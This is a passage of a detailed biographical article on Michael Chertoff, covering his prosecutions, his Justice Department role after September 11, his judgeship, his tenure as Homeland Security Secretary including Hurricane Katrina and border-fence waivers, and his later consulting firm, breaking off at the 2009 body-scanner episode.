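# Michael Chertoff: prosecutor, judge, Homeland Security Secretary and security consultant

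## Prosecutor and judge, 1978 to 2005

Michael Chertoff (born November 28, 1953 in Elizabeth, New Jersey) is an American lawyer who ran the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from 2005 to 2009. Before that he prosecuted Mafia bosses in New York, headed the Justice Department's Criminal Division on September 11, 2001, and sat as a federal appeals judge. He later co-founded a security consultancy, the Chertoff Group, and has advised on cybersecurity, elections and artificial intelligence.

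### Training and the Mafia Commission trial

Chertoff graduated from Harvard College in 1975 and Harvard Law School in 1978, according to *Michael Chertoff*, a biography published by The Chertoff Group, the firm he founded. He then spent two years as a law clerk, doing research and drafting for judges. He clerked first for Murray Gurfein on the federal appeals court in New York and then, in 1979 and 1980, for Justice William Brennan at the Supreme Court. He spent three years at the law firm Latham & Watkins before Rudolph Giuliani, the US Attorney in Manhattan, hired him as an assistant US Attorney in 1983. A US Attorney is a district's chief federal prosecutor, appointed by the president, and the assistants take most of the office's cases to court.

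His best-known case was the Mafia Commission trial of 1986. New York's five Mafia families had long settled their disputes through a council of bosses, the Commission. Prosecutors charged the council itself as a criminal enterprise under RICO, a 1970 law against running an organisation through a pattern of crimes, which let them try leaders of rival families together. The crimes included extortion, loan-sharking and the murders of a Mafia boss and two associates, according to Senator Orrin Hatch in the Congressional Record's *Nomination of Michael Chertoff to Be Secretary of Homeland Security* (2005). In November 1986 the jury convicted all eight defendants. The judge sentenced seven of them to 100 years each and the eighth to 40.

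The Chertoff Group states that he led the simultaneous prosecution of the heads of five major families. The case "charged" all five bosses, as Hatch said, but only Anthony Salerno, Anthony Corallo and Carmine Persico were still defendants at the Commission verdict. Gunmen killed Paul Castellano, head of the Gambino family, in December 1985, and the court separated the case of Philip Rastelli of the Bonanno family, whom a Brooklyn jury convicted on other charges. Chertoff led the government's team in the courtroom, but Giuliani's office brought the charges.

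### New Jersey, Whitewater and racial profiling

Chertoff moved to the US Attorney's office in New Jersey as its second-in-command and took charge of it in 1990. Hatch credited him with another Mafia case from this period, against the third-ranking member of the Genovese family and others. A jury convicted the main defendants of murdering a mob associate and conspiring to kill John Gotti, the Gambino boss. They received prison terms of 75 to 80 years.

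Two fraud cases stand out from his time in charge. His office convicted Gerald McCann, the mayor of Jersey City, over a savings-and-loan fraud unconnected with city business. McCann lost the mayoralty and served two years in prison. In 1993 Chertoff was among the prosecutors who tried Eddie Antar, founder of the electronics chain Crazy Eddie, for racketeering and securities fraud. The jury convicted Antar, but the appeals court threw out the verdict in 1995 for reasons unrelated to the prosecutors' evidence. The trial judge had said that his goal from the first day was to get the public's money back, and the appeals judges thought this showed bias. Antar pleaded guilty in 1996.

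When Bill Clinton became president in 1993, Chertoff, a Republican, kept his post at the request of New Jersey's Democratic senator Bill Bradley. He left in 1994 to return to Latham & Watkins. For the next seven years he defended companies and individuals, including the country's largest hospital company, in criminal investigations, according to Covington & Burling, the law firm he joined after his later government service.

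He also took on public work, some of it partisan. He was the Republicans' special counsel in the Senate's inquiry into Whitewater, a failed Arkansas land venture of Bill and Hillary Clinton, according to a later PBS report by Kwame Holman. The inquiry led to no charges against either Clinton. In 2000 he became counsel to a New Jersey Senate committee examining whether state police stopped drivers because of their race. Hatch said the committee held nine hearings and concluded that a former state attorney general had misled it and tried to hide the extent of the practice from the US Justice Department. Jon Corzine, a Democratic senator from New Jersey in 2005, cited the inquiry as the best evidence that Chertoff could weigh public safety against civil liberties. Chertoff also represented three men on death row in Arkansas through the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation,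 and won the reversal of all three death sentences on appeal.

### The Criminal Division and the September 11 detentions

The Criminal Division, headed by an Assistant Attorney General, oversees federal criminal law for the whole country. It had 800 people in 2001, according to President George W. Bush in The White House's *President Nominates Michael Chertoff as Secretary of Homeland Security* (2005). Chertoff probably took charge of it in May 2001. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Nomination of Hon. Michael Chertoff* (2005), the transcript of his confirmation hearing, Senator Carl Levin of Michigan gave Chertoff's term as May 2001 to March 2003. Chertoff, under oath, corrected only the end date, to "May or June". By June 2001 he was testifying to Congress on cybercrime. Some biographical listings have him starting on 20 January 2001, the day of Bush's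 inauguration, but the Senate must approve the appointment and rarely reaches posts below the cabinet on a president's first day.

On September 11 he was the senior Justice Department official at the FBI's command centre. He told the senators in 2005 that he had been struck by how easily 19 hijackers had entered the country and boarded their planes. He inferred that others had helped them, knowingly or not, and feared further, possibly worse, attacks. He helped plan an ordinary investigation at enormous scale and speed. Agents were to follow every lead the hijackers had left, down to phone numbers on scraps of paper in a rented car. If a lead took them to someone who had broken immigration or criminal law, the government would seek to detain that person while it checked for a link to terrorism.

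In 2003 the Justice Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported on how this had gone. Senator Joseph Lieberman put the main findings to Chertoff at the hearing:

- The government had held more than 760 people on immigration violations, for an average of 80 days, mainly because the FBI was slow to clear them.
- Agents had come across many of them by coincidence, or through anonymous tips about Arab or Muslim neighbours who kept unusual hours.
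- A significant number could not call a lawyer or their family, and guards physically abused some.
- Prosecutors charged none of them in connection with terrorism.

Senator Richard Durbin used a wider count of at least 1,200 immigrants rounded up, most of them Arab or Muslim, and quoted the Inspector General's phrase "a pattern of physical and verbal abuse". Senator Edward Kennedy, in the Congressional Record (2005), identified the policy behind the long detentions as "hold until cleared". Under this policy, a person with no known tie to terrorism stayed in custody until the FBI had ruled out any such tie.

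Chertoff accepted responsibility for the plan and called it reasonable, but he denied any part in deciding where or how to house detainees. He said he had not known at the time that people were being kept from lawyers, and that this should not have happened. According to Hillary Clinton, then a senator for New York, the Inspector General found that Justice officials including Chertoff knew of the clearance delays at the time and that the department should have done more. Chertoff agreed that he had known of the delays, and said he had raised them with the FBI a couple of times.

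Chertoff and his critics also disagreed about whether the detentions were lawful. *Chertoff’s Role in Aug. 2002 Torture Memo Called into Question* (2005), a report by the left-leaning news programme Democracy Now!, credited him with leading a move to jail hundreds of Muslim and Arab men "without pressing charges". Replying to a similar challenge, Chertoff wrote that every detainee was held on a criminal charge, an immigration violation or a judge's warrant for a material witness. Senator Patrick Leahy placed this answer in the Congressional Record. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a man could be lawfully held for months without facing a criminal charge. An immigration violation is a lawful ground for detention but usually a civil matter, and a material witness is not accused of a crime. Chertoff had told the Senate in November 2001 that the department was acting in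 complete accordance with the law. By 2005 he still defended the legal basis for the detentions, but conceded that the policy "could have been implemented better".

### The Patriot Act and the terrorism cases

In the same weeks, Chertoff's division worked with senators, including Hatch and Leahy, on the text of the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's powers to investigate terrorism. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001. Chertoff most valued the part that removed the "wall" between intelligence and criminal prosecutors. He testified that when he took the job, he was surprised to learn how much intelligence on terrorism he was "legally forbidden to see", and that access to this intelligence let prosecutors bring cases they could not have brought before.

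Leahy doubted that the law had been the obstacle. He pointed to a Justice Department opinion from 2000 that already allowed criminal investigators to share some surveillance material with intelligence agencies, and to the 9/11 Commission's finding that officials had misunderstood and misapplied the rules. Chertoff conceded in writing that the department had changed some procedures, with court approval, before the Act took effect. But his complaint was about information going from intelligence officers to criminal investigators, the opposite of what the 2000 opinion covered. Leahy's evidence weakens the claim that only a new statute could help, but it does not show that the statute was unnecessary.

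Chertoff also oversaw the prosecution of Zacarias Moussaoui, whom a grand jury in Virginia indicted in December 2001 for conspiring in the September 11 plot. Moussaoui pleaded guilty in April 2005 and received a life sentence in 2006, both after Chertoff had left the Justice Department. The case of John Walker Lindh, an American captured with the Taliban in Afghanistan, ended in 2002 with a plea bargain and a 20-year sentence.

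At the 2005 hearing Senator Mark Dayton read out a magazine's allegation that prosecutors had offered Lindh that bargain to keep him from describing his treatment in court. Soldiers had reportedly left him, wounded and blindfolded, taped to a stretcher in an unheated shipping container. As part of the deal he reportedly signed a statement that no one had intentionally mistreated him. Chertoff answered that Lindh's lawyers had already set out the allegations in public filings, so there was nothing left to suppress, and that such waivers were common in plea agreements. He added that he did not have the agreement in front of him. His point about secrecy is a good one, but the plea came just before a hearing at which Lindh could have testified and a judge could have ruled on his treatment, and that hearing never took place.

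### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of false accounting. Chertoff formed the Enron Task Force, a team of prosecutors that Covington & Burling credits with more than 20 convictions, including those of the chief executives Jeffrey Skilling and Kenneth Lay. A jury convicted Skilling and Lay in May 2006, three years after Chertoff had left the Justice Department. Lay died that July, before he could appeal, and the trial judge vacated his conviction.

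The prosecution most clearly from Chertoff's own tenure was that of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, whose staff had shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of corruptly persuading employees to withhold documents from an official proceeding. Andersen effectively dissolved, with the loss of some 26,000 jobs. In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful, and had not required them to connect the shredding with any particular proceeding. The justices held that the statute applies only to people who know they are doing wrong. They did not find Andersen innocent, and the government could have retried the case, but by then little of the firm remained.

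### The interrogation memorandum

The hardest questions of the 2005 hearing concerned legal advice that Chertoff had given in private. US law makes torture a crime and defines it as an official's act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering". What counts as torture therefore depends largely on the meaning of "severe". On 1 August 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch and is separate from the Criminal Division, sent the White House a memorandum on that question. Its lawyers concluded that physical pain was "severe" only if it was as intense as the pain of a grave injury, for example one in which an organ fails or the victim dies, which meant that a great deal of cruelty was not torture. The department withdrew the memorandum in 2004, after it became public.

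Levin was concerned because Chertoff had acknowledged seeing a draft, and because the *New York Times* had just reported that the CIA consulted him several times about whether its officers risked prosecution for particular techniques. One technique that officers could reportedly use without fear of prosecution was strapping a man down and making him feel that he was drowning.

Under oath, Chertoff said that the memorandum's definition was not "sufficiently comprehensive". Asked whether he had objected in 2002, he said he could not remember whether the draft contained that language. He confirmed that he had spoken with lawyers for the intelligence community but would not name the agency. He was sure they had mentioned a number of techniques, but found it hard to separate what he had heard then from what he had since read in the press. He said he had always told them that he would not approve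 anything in advance, that a prosecutor would look for an honest and diligent effort to stay within the law, and that they "had better be very careful". He agreed when Levin asked whether he would therefore have given neither a yes nor a no on simulated drowning. He told Lieberman that he had never seen a second, classified memorandum that reportedly dealt with specific methods.

Leahy thought that even this much was a mistake, because Chertoff might have to decide whether to prosecute the interrogators and had been telling their lawyers how he would approach the decision. Chertoff replied in writing that refusing to help other government lawyers would have been "a dereliction of my duty". That does not fully answer the objection. If a prosecutor looks for good faith, an interrogator's best protection is a Justice Department opinion that the technique is legal, and the Office of Legal Counsel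 was writing one. Chertoff may have meant his advice purely as a warning, but a lawyer who wanted to protect interrogators from prosecution could still have used it.

Levin also produced FBI e-mails from 2004, which had been released through a lawsuit with many names blacked out. The e-mails described agents' unease about military interrogations at Guantánamo Bay and mentioned meetings with four people from the Criminal Division. Chertoff testified that he had not been aware of anything at Guantánamo "approaching torture". Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, later stressed to the Senate that he had said he was not aware, rather than that he did not recall. He had in fact told the committee both that he was not aware of abuse and that he did not recall any discussion of the military's techniques beyond whether the questioning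 was effective.

The administration refused to release the names, citing the Privacy Act, and withheld a document that reportedly advised the CIA on specific techniques. Kennedy called this a cover-up in the same speech in which he backed the nomination, according to the Congressional Record. Senators therefore voted on Chertoff's own account of what he had told the intelligence lawyers, with no note or memorandum of the conversations to check it against.

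### Liberty and security

Early in the hearing, Collins read out part of a speech that Chertoff gave at Rutgers Law School in 2003. In the speech, he argued that an official in a crisis "has to rely on foresight because he has no hindsight", and that it is unfair to judge him afterwards by what he could not have known. But he said it would be foolish not to learn from hindsight once it is available, and that measures people accept in an emergency need harder testing later.

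Chertoff told Collins that the department had done everything it could to strike the right balance after September 11, and that some imperfections were inevitable. People "cannot live in liberty without security", he said, yet they "would not want to live in security without liberty". Several senators quoted the line back with approval, but it commits him to very little, since hardly anyone would dispute either half. The Rutgers argument is better evidence of how he judged his own record. In it he defended the detention policy as a decision made with little information and treated the Inspector General's findings as lessons for next time, though Clinton had hoped for more regret.

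### The Third Circuit and *Doe v. Groody*

Bush nominated Chertoff in March 2003 to the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from federal trial courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Its judges usually sit in panels of three and decide whether the lower court got the law right, without holding trials or taking new evidence. Only the Supreme Court ranks above them. The Senate confirmed Chertoff by 88 votes to 1 on 9 June 2003. Hillary Clinton cast the only vote against him, in protest at how his staff had treated junior White House employees during the Whitewater inquiry.

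He served for less than two years. His most discussed opinion, *Doe v. Groody* (2004), concerned a police search of a Pennsylvania house for methamphetamine. In a sworn affidavit, the police had asked to search everyone they found there, but the warrant the magistrate signed named only the suspected dealer as a person to be searched. Officers found his wife and their ten-year-old daughter at the house. A female officer took them to a bathroom, made them lift and lower their clothing, and found no drugs. The family sued.

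The officers claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from such suits unless they have violated a clearly established right. They argued that the warrant should be read together with the affidavit. Chertoff, writing for a majority of two, disagreed. He found that the warrant referred to the affidavit for the reasons behind the search and did not adopt it as a list of people to search. If police could use their own application to widen what a magistrate had granted, he reasoned, the magistrate's approval would be a rubber stamp. He also concluded that any reasonable officer should have known that searching the mother and daughter needed its own justification, so the officers had no immunity and the suit could go ahead.

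Samuel Alito, who had been US Attorney for New Jersey just before Chertoff and would join the Supreme Court in 2006, dissented. He disliked the search of the girl as much as his colleagues did. But he thought judges should read warrants with common sense, because busy non-specialists draft them in a hurry, and that the magistrate had plainly meant to grant what the police asked for. Even if that was wrong, he thought the officers were entitled to immunity because a reasonable officer could have believed it.

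The disagreement was only about how to read one form, but in it Chertoff, a former prosecutor, held the police to the exact terms of their authority. Anyone can check his reasoning in that case, which is not possible with his advice to the intelligence lawyers.

### Confirmation to Homeland Security

Bush named Chertoff to lead DHS on 11 January 2005, after his first choice, the former New York police commissioner Bernard Kerik, withdrew. Chertoff would have to give up a lifetime judgeship, and Collins began by asking why he would do so. He answered that helping to protect the country was "the one call I could not decline". Apart from Levin's questions, the hearing was friendly. Holman reported that it was not "in the least contentious". Senators spent most of the hearing on ports, railways, chemical plants, cybersecurity and their own states' shares of federal grants.

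The committee endorsed him with no votes against and one member voting "present". On 15 February several Democrats, including Clinton, told the full Senate that they remained troubled by the detentions and the withheld documents but would vote for him anyway. The Senate confirmed Chertoff 98 to 0, and he took office the same day.

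## Secretary of Homeland Security, 2005 to 2009

### The Second Stage Review

DHS was barely two years old when Chertoff took it over. Collins said at his Senate confirmation hearing that Congress had built it from 22 agencies with some 185,000 employees. The Coast Guard, the border services, the airport screeners and FEMA (the federal disaster-response agency) answered to one Secretary, but they still ran several separate crisis centres and more than ten intelligence offices.

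Chertoff began with a review of the whole department. Eighteen teams, drawing on more than 250 staff, worked out how they would solve particular problems if existing structures did not constrain them. He announced the results on 13 July 2005 in a speech, *Secretary Michael Chertoff U.S. Department of Homeland Security Second Stage Review Remarks*. The seven main operating agencies would report directly to him. A new policy office would plan for the whole department, a chief intelligence officer would combine intelligence from the separate offices, and a director of operations would run a single crisis hub.

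Chertoff's changes to disaster management soon proved the most important. He decided to move planning, training, exercises and grants into a new preparedness directorate and leave FEMA with response and recovery, which he called "a mission that it performs superbly". Hurricane Katrina struck less than seven weeks later. The reorganisation took effect on 1 October 2005, and Chertoff had carried out most of it within a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Reorganization* (2006).

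### Spending by risk

In the same speech Chertoff said that DHS could not protect everything and should spend according to risk, which he broke into three variables. Threat is the chance that someone will attack a place, vulnerability is the chance that the attack will succeed, and consequence is the harm the attack would do.

*Homeland Security* (2008), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes how the formula for the department's main grants to states and cities changed. Until 2003 it was based largely on population. In 2004 and 2005 officials added scores for threat, critical infrastructure and population density. From 2006 they multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence.

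Suppose two cities of a million people each have $13 million to share. Dividing it by population gives each $6.5 million. If analysts rate the threat to the first city four times as high and the likely harm three times as high, and consider the two equally vulnerable, the first city's risk is 12 times the second's. Dividing the money by risk then gives the first city $12 million and the second $1 million.

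New York expected to gain from such a formula. Chertoff said in January 2006 that the grants were "not party favors to be distributed as widely as possible". That year, New York's grant under the main programme for cities fell by 40 per cent, from $207.5 million to about $124.5 million, while Louisville's rose from $5 million to $8.5 million and Omaha's from $5.1 million to $8.3 million. These figures come from *How the Department of Homeland Security has explained its funding cuts*, a hostile but well-documented compilation by the Office of Congresswoman Carolyn B. Maloney.

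Chertoff and his officials gave several explanations. Congress had cut the whole programme, though only by about 15 per cent, and the department had ranked New York's application in the bottom quarter for quality. Chertoff added that the 2005 grant had been unusually large to make up for a tiny one in 2004. The city's average grant over the previous three years, $135 million, roughly supports his account.

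One of his defences was an analogy. He told National Public Radio that a householder whose front door has been broken down puts locks on it first, but at some point should look at the back door and the windows. This reasoning is sound, because money already spent makes a city less vulnerable and the next dollar may do more good elsewhere. But the department's formula could not account for this, at least in 2007 and 2008, the two years that GAO examined. Officials gave every state and city the same vulnerability score, 1.0, so earlier spending on security did not lower a city's score.

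GAO still called the method generally reasonable. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was harsher, finding many of the department's risk models weak, partly because they were too complicated for managers to use or for anyone to validate. Neither body could establish whether the grants had prevented an attack, because when no attack occurs, auditors can rarely tell whether protection worked or nobody was planning one.

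### Hurricane Katrina, day by day

Katrina made landfall on Monday 29 August 2005. It killed more than 1,500 people and devastated 90,000 square miles, according to the executive summary of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). The other main inquiry was the House select committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006). The committee's 11 members were all Republicans because Democrats had refused to join, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scathing Katrina Report*. Several Democrats who took part anyway agreed with the main results, according to WUSF's *House Report Cites Failures on Katrina Response* (2006). Party rivalry therefore does not explain the House report's severe criticism of a Republican administration.

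The National Response Plan, then less than a year old, gave the Secretary of Homeland Security four powers that FEMA's director did not have:

- to declare an "incident of national significance";
- to convene a group of senior officials from across the government, who would work out what the disaster area would need several days ahead;
- to name a "principal federal official" to coordinate the response on the ground;
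- to invoke the plan's Catastrophic Incident Annex, which told agencies to send help without waiting for a state to ask.

The House committee concluded that Chertoff used these powers "late, ineffectively, or not at all". Its account and the Senate's are consistent enough to trace his actions through the week.

On Saturday 27 August, forecasters expected a category 4 or 5 hurricane to hit New Orleans, whose levees could withstand about a category 3. President Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana. The House committee thought that Chertoff should have acted by then. According to *Federal Preparations*, a chapter of the Senate report, he was at home working on other matters, and his only apparent involvement was a briefing on FEMA's video conference. Janet Benini, who had worked on the annex's operating details for the White House, e-mailed FEMA to ask if there was any talk of using it. An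 official replied that he had heard none.

On Sunday 28 August, Chertoff joined the video conference. Michael Brown, FEMA's director, urged everyone to fill the supply lines with goods, and officials from Louisiana and Mississippi said they had what they needed. Chertoff asked whether Brown wanted anything from the rest of DHS and whether he had contacted the Defense Department, and Brown reassured him on both. Chertoff also spoke to three governors. He did not ask how much material was on its way or whether it would be enough, although a draft report by the department's inspector general had criticised FEMA's supply system in June. Meanwhile, White House officials were pressing the head of the DHS operations centre to convene the senior group.

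At about 11 a.m. on Monday 29 August, Marty Bahamonde, a FEMA public affairs official in New Orleans, heard that the 17th Street Canal levee had broken. He flew over the city in a Coast Guard helicopter early that evening, estimated that 80 per cent of it was under water, and phoned Brown. The DHS operations centre issued his report at 10:30 p.m., and the White House received it after midnight. Officials there did not treat the breach as confirmed until about 6:30 the next morning. The delay mattered because water stops spilling over a levee when the storm surge falls, but water from Lake Pontchartrain kept pouring through the breach until the floodwater was level with the lake.

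On Tuesday 30 August, Chertoff learned of the breach at about 7 a.m. and flew to Atlanta as planned, for a meeting on avian flu and a visit to FEMA's regional operations centre. In New Orleans a FEMA official, Phil Parr, saw the water reaching the Superdome, where thousands were sheltering, and asked for hundreds of buses. The House committee identified his request as the first federal decision to get buses. That evening, about 36 hours after landfall, Chertoff convened the senior group and named Brown principal federal official, although Brown had not taken the training required for the role.

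**Wednesday to Saturday.** Large numbers of buses and boats did not arrive until Thursday, the day FEMA first approached the Defense Department about taking over the supply operation. According to the Senate report, DHS leaders also became fully engaged that day. Federal troops did not arrive in force until Saturday, after the Superdome and the convention centre had emptied. Chertoff never invoked the annex, but some officials acted as if he had. Florida's emergency chief, Craig Fugate, shipped water and ice to Mississippi and left the paperwork for later.

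### Blame, and Chertoff's defence

Both inquiries blamed many people and agencies. *Overview*, the Senate report's list of conclusions, states that Brown lacked the leadership skills for his job and "willfully failed to communicate" with Chertoff. FEMA could not track its shipments. The state transport department had accepted responsibility for evacuation transport but had done nothing to prepare. New Orleans had promised in its plan to help people without cars, commonly estimated at about 100,000, but had made no arrangements to do so. The House committee faulted the White House for failing to resolve conflicting damage reports and for discounting Bahamonde's, which was correct. The Coast Guard, also part of DHS, did well. It had practised for hurricanes, did not wait for requests and saved more than 33,000 people.

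Chertoff testified under oath on 15 February 2006, in a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2007). He accepted responsibility for the department's performance and said that people had suffered longer than they should have, but he denied that he had been detached. He argued that Bush's emergency declaration had automatically made Katrina an incident of national significance and had given FEMA the legal authority it needed. He said that he was no hurricane expert and had listened on Sunday to dozens of people who were. By his account, he stayed away from Louisiana on Monday to avoid getting in the way of the officials running the response. That evening he received a report that no breach had been confirmed, and he went to bed believing that New Orleans had escaped the worst.

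Levin produced an e-mail, widely circulated among officials, that reported a breach and up to eight feet of water in the Ninth Ward. "Something's not working well in your shop if you're not notified," he said, according to Government Executive's *Senators grill Homeland Security chief over Katrina response* (2006).

Chertoff's reliance on the Sunday reassurances is easier to defend than his failure to use the annex. He could reasonably have believed Colonel Jeff Smith, who told the Sunday conference that Louisiana had no unmet needs. Smith later called the failure to invoke the annex the biggest single failure of the federal response. Chertoff said he did not invoke it because it applied only to disasters with little or no warning. But the annex says only that a catastrophe *may* come that way, and his reading would have the government do less for a catastrophe it had foreseen.

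Brown's appointment is also hard to explain. Chertoff testified that he had not named a principal federal official earlier because the post carried no power of command and Brown already had enough authority. Yet he also called Brown his "battlefield commander", although the plan gave the post no command over federal operations. DHS had to give Brown's replacement, Coast Guard Admiral Thad Allen, a second title before he could commit federal money. Chertoff said he would have acted differently if he had known Brown would deliberately bypass him.

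A year before Katrina, a federal exercise had simulated a hurricane that flooded New Orleans and killed 60,000 people. On the Sunday before landfall, DHS's own analysts warned that the city could be under water for weeks or months. Katrina is therefore a poor case for the defence Chertoff had set out in his 2003 Rutgers speech, that nobody should judge an official by what he could not have foreseen.

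Investigators established the order of events from timestamped e-mails and logs, but they knew much less about what earlier orders would have achieved. Agencies had never properly practised using the annex, and its operating supplement was still a draft. The Senate committee thought that invoking it might have brought ships and helicopters sooner, but admitted that this was speculative. Chertoff's delay probably slowed the evacuation, though neither inquiry could show by how much or how many people died as a result.

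### FEMA after Katrina

Allen took over the response on 9 September 2005, and Brown resigned three days later. Before the next hurricane season Chertoff promised to connect the FEMA and DHS operations centres, track supplies, register victims faster and buy better communications equipment. He also assigned 27 federal officials to their posts in advance so that they could train with the states, according to American City and County's *Senate Homeland Security Committee*.

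The Senate committee wanted to replace FEMA with a new agency. Congress instead passed a law in October 2006 that kept FEMA inside DHS and strengthened it. FEMA's head now had to have experience in emergency management and could advise the president directly. The law also let the federal government send help before a state asked, and returned most of the preparedness work to FEMA. This last change took effect in 2007 and largely reversed Chertoff's separation of planning from response, the part of his review most relevant to disasters, after about 18 months. Nearly two million people left southern Louisiana before Hurricane Gustav in 2008, some on buses and trains arranged in advance. The levees held, so Gustav tested the new evacuation plans but not the government's ability to rescue people from a flooded city.

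### The border fence and the waivers

Chertoff made full use of his power to waive laws that could delay the building of barriers on the Mexican border, though he had left another of his strongest powers unused during Katrina. A 1996 law had allowed the government to set aside two environmental statutes to build barriers. The REAL ID Act of May 2005 extended this to "all legal requirements" that the Secretary, in his "sole discretion", thought it necessary to waive for fast construction. Opponents could sue only on constitutional grounds and within 60 days, and could appeal only to the Supreme Court.

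While the bill was before Congress, the Congressional Research Service reported finding no identical provision in federal law. Many statutes let officials waive particular rules, but this one combined a power to waive any law with an instruction to override anything that conflicted with it.

Chertoff issued five waivers. The third, in October 2007, came about two weeks after a federal judge stopped work in Arizona's San Pedro conservation area because the environmental review looked inadequate. The last two, on 1 April 2008, covered about 470 miles of border between California and Texas, and a combined levee and barrier in Hidalgo County, Texas. Together they set aside more than 30 laws, including the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Water Act and statutes protecting Native American graves and religious freedom.

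The department argued that waiving the laws would let it build the fence faster. Congress had called for hundreds of miles of fencing by the end of 2008, and a single lawsuit could have delayed a section past that deadline. Chertoff said that crime at the border does not stop for "endless debate or protracted litigation". He promised to keep consulting local people and limiting environmental damage, but with the laws waived nobody could sue him for breaking that promise. The department still missed its target for the end of 2008.

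Two conservation groups challenged the San Pedro waiver, arguing that Congress had unconstitutionally given an official its power to repeal laws. The trial judge disagreed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2008 and turned away a challenge to the April waivers a year later. Neither refusal decided whether the power is constitutional, and no appeals court has reviewed the trial court rulings because the statute bars ordinary appeals. Congress had allowed Chertoff to widen his own powers as Secretary, though as a judge in *Doe v. Groody* he had refused to let police widen a warrant on their own authority. Later secretaries of both parties have also used the waiver power.

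Chertoff had always said that fences alone would fail and that migrants also needed legal ways to come and work. He and Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez negotiated a 2007 bill that combined tougher enforcement with a temporary-worker programme and legal status for many people already in the country illegally. The bill failed in the Senate that June, 14 votes short of the 60 it needed to proceed.

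### Cybersecurity

Senator Robert Bennett of Utah questioned Chertoff about cybersecurity at the 2005 confirmation hearing. That July Chertoff created the post of assistant secretary for cyber and telecommunications security, but he did not fill it until September 2006.

The larger effort began in January 2008, when Bush signed a classified directive setting up the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative. DHS was to protect civilian agencies' networks. It set out to reduce their thousands of internet connections to a number it could watch, and to monitor the traffic with a system called Einstein. The first version recorded which computers had communicated and how much data had passed between them, so analysts often found an intrusion only afterwards. The second compared the traffic itself with the signatures of known attacks and raised an alarm when it found a match. A new National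 Cyber Security Center was to combine information from the government's separate monitoring centres.

Chertoff made the public case for the initiative in April 2008 at the RSA Conference, the security industry's main gathering, where he compared the effort needed to the Manhattan Project. Private companies own most of the networks that Americans depend on, but the plan's secrecy made it hard for them to take part. In May Lieberman and Collins, normally his allies on the subject, wrote to him asking for basic facts about the initiative, including the purpose of the new centre. The Senate Armed Services Committee also objected to the amount of classification.

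The centre's first director, the entrepreneur Rod Beckstrom, resigned in March 2009, weeks after Chertoff left office. He complained that the centre had received five weeks' worth of funding in a year and that the National Security Agency, the military's electronic intelligence service, effectively controlled DHS's cyber work. GAO reported in 2010 that agencies still had overlapping and uncertain responsibilities under the initiative.

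Einstein lasted longer, but it could detect only attacks that someone had already identified. In 2015 the government discovered that hackers had taken the background-check records of some 21 million people from its personnel office. Einstein had not detected the hackers because it did not yet have the signatures of their attack.

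## Consulting, law practice and boards since 2009

The incoming Obama administration asked Chertoff to stay for the handover, so he left office on 21 January 2009, a day after the inauguration. By the end of April he had joined a law firm and opened a consultancy, and he still worked at both in 2026.

### The Chertoff Group

Sources usually date the founding of the Chertoff Group to 2 February 2009, but the firm was probably little more than a plan at first. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 26 March that Chertoff was going to form it, according to SourceWatch's *Chertoff Group*. Silverberg (2009), in *Michael Chertoff on His New Firm*, interviewed him on 28 April, when the firm was still waiting for its telephones. Chertoff said it had opened "in the last couple of weeks".

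Five of the six principals had run DHS together: Chertoff, his deputy Paul Schneider, his chief of staff Chad Sweet, his intelligence chief Charles Allen and Admiral Jay Cohen, who had headed the department's science and technology branch. The sixth was Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency. The Chertoff Group's *Strengthening Security, Accelerating Growth* now names Chertoff and Sweet as the firm's founders. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, also links the firm to Jayson Ahern, who was acting head of Customs and Border Protection in 2009, and to Timothy Keating, a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific.

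Chertoff told Silverberg that he expected two kinds of customer. The first was investors and defence contractors who wanted to enter the homeland security market but could not tell which technologies would meet a need. The second was companies, state and local governments and some foreign governments that wanted to protect themselves. He gave the example of a business that guards its network against hackers but forgets that a natural disaster could also bring it down. He wanted the firm to be shaped like a "cylinder", with many senior people and few juniors, so that clients would be paying for experience.

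Most of the principals' experience was in government, and much of it was recent. A contractor deciding what to build for DHS could consult the people who had set the department's priorities until that January. Chertoff thought this benefited the country as well as the clients. His public advice on what the government should buy could also affect his clients' sales.

Advice on buying and selling companies became a larger part of the business. When The Chertoff Group opened a San Francisco office in December 2011, it described its work as consulting, business development and advice on mergers and acquisitions for security, defence and government-services companies (The Chertoff Group, 2011). By 2026 it called itself an investment bank as well as an advisory firm (The Chertoff Group, *Chertoff Group CEO and Co-Founder Chad Sweet*). It still sold security advice. In *Michele Iversen Chertoff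 Group on Cyber, Supply Chain, AI*, Pat Host (2026) interviewed one of its principals about artificial intelligence, supply chains and the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors.

The Chertoff Group's leadership has changed little. Sweet, the first chief operating officer, became chief executive, and Chertoff went from chairman to executive chairman. Both held those posts in the summer of 2026. That spring, Hayden and Allen still shared an executive assistant at the firm.

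Much less is known about who pays the firm. In 2009 Chertoff would not name his clients or say how many he had. A private American company does not have to publish its clients, fees or owners, so although the firm's website is good evidence of who works there, it is not a reliable guide to whose interests they serve.

### The body-scanner dispute

One client became publicly known within a year. On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. A metal detector cannot find such a bomb, but a body scanner, which images what is under a passenger's clothes, might. Only 40 of these scanners were in use, at 19 American airports.

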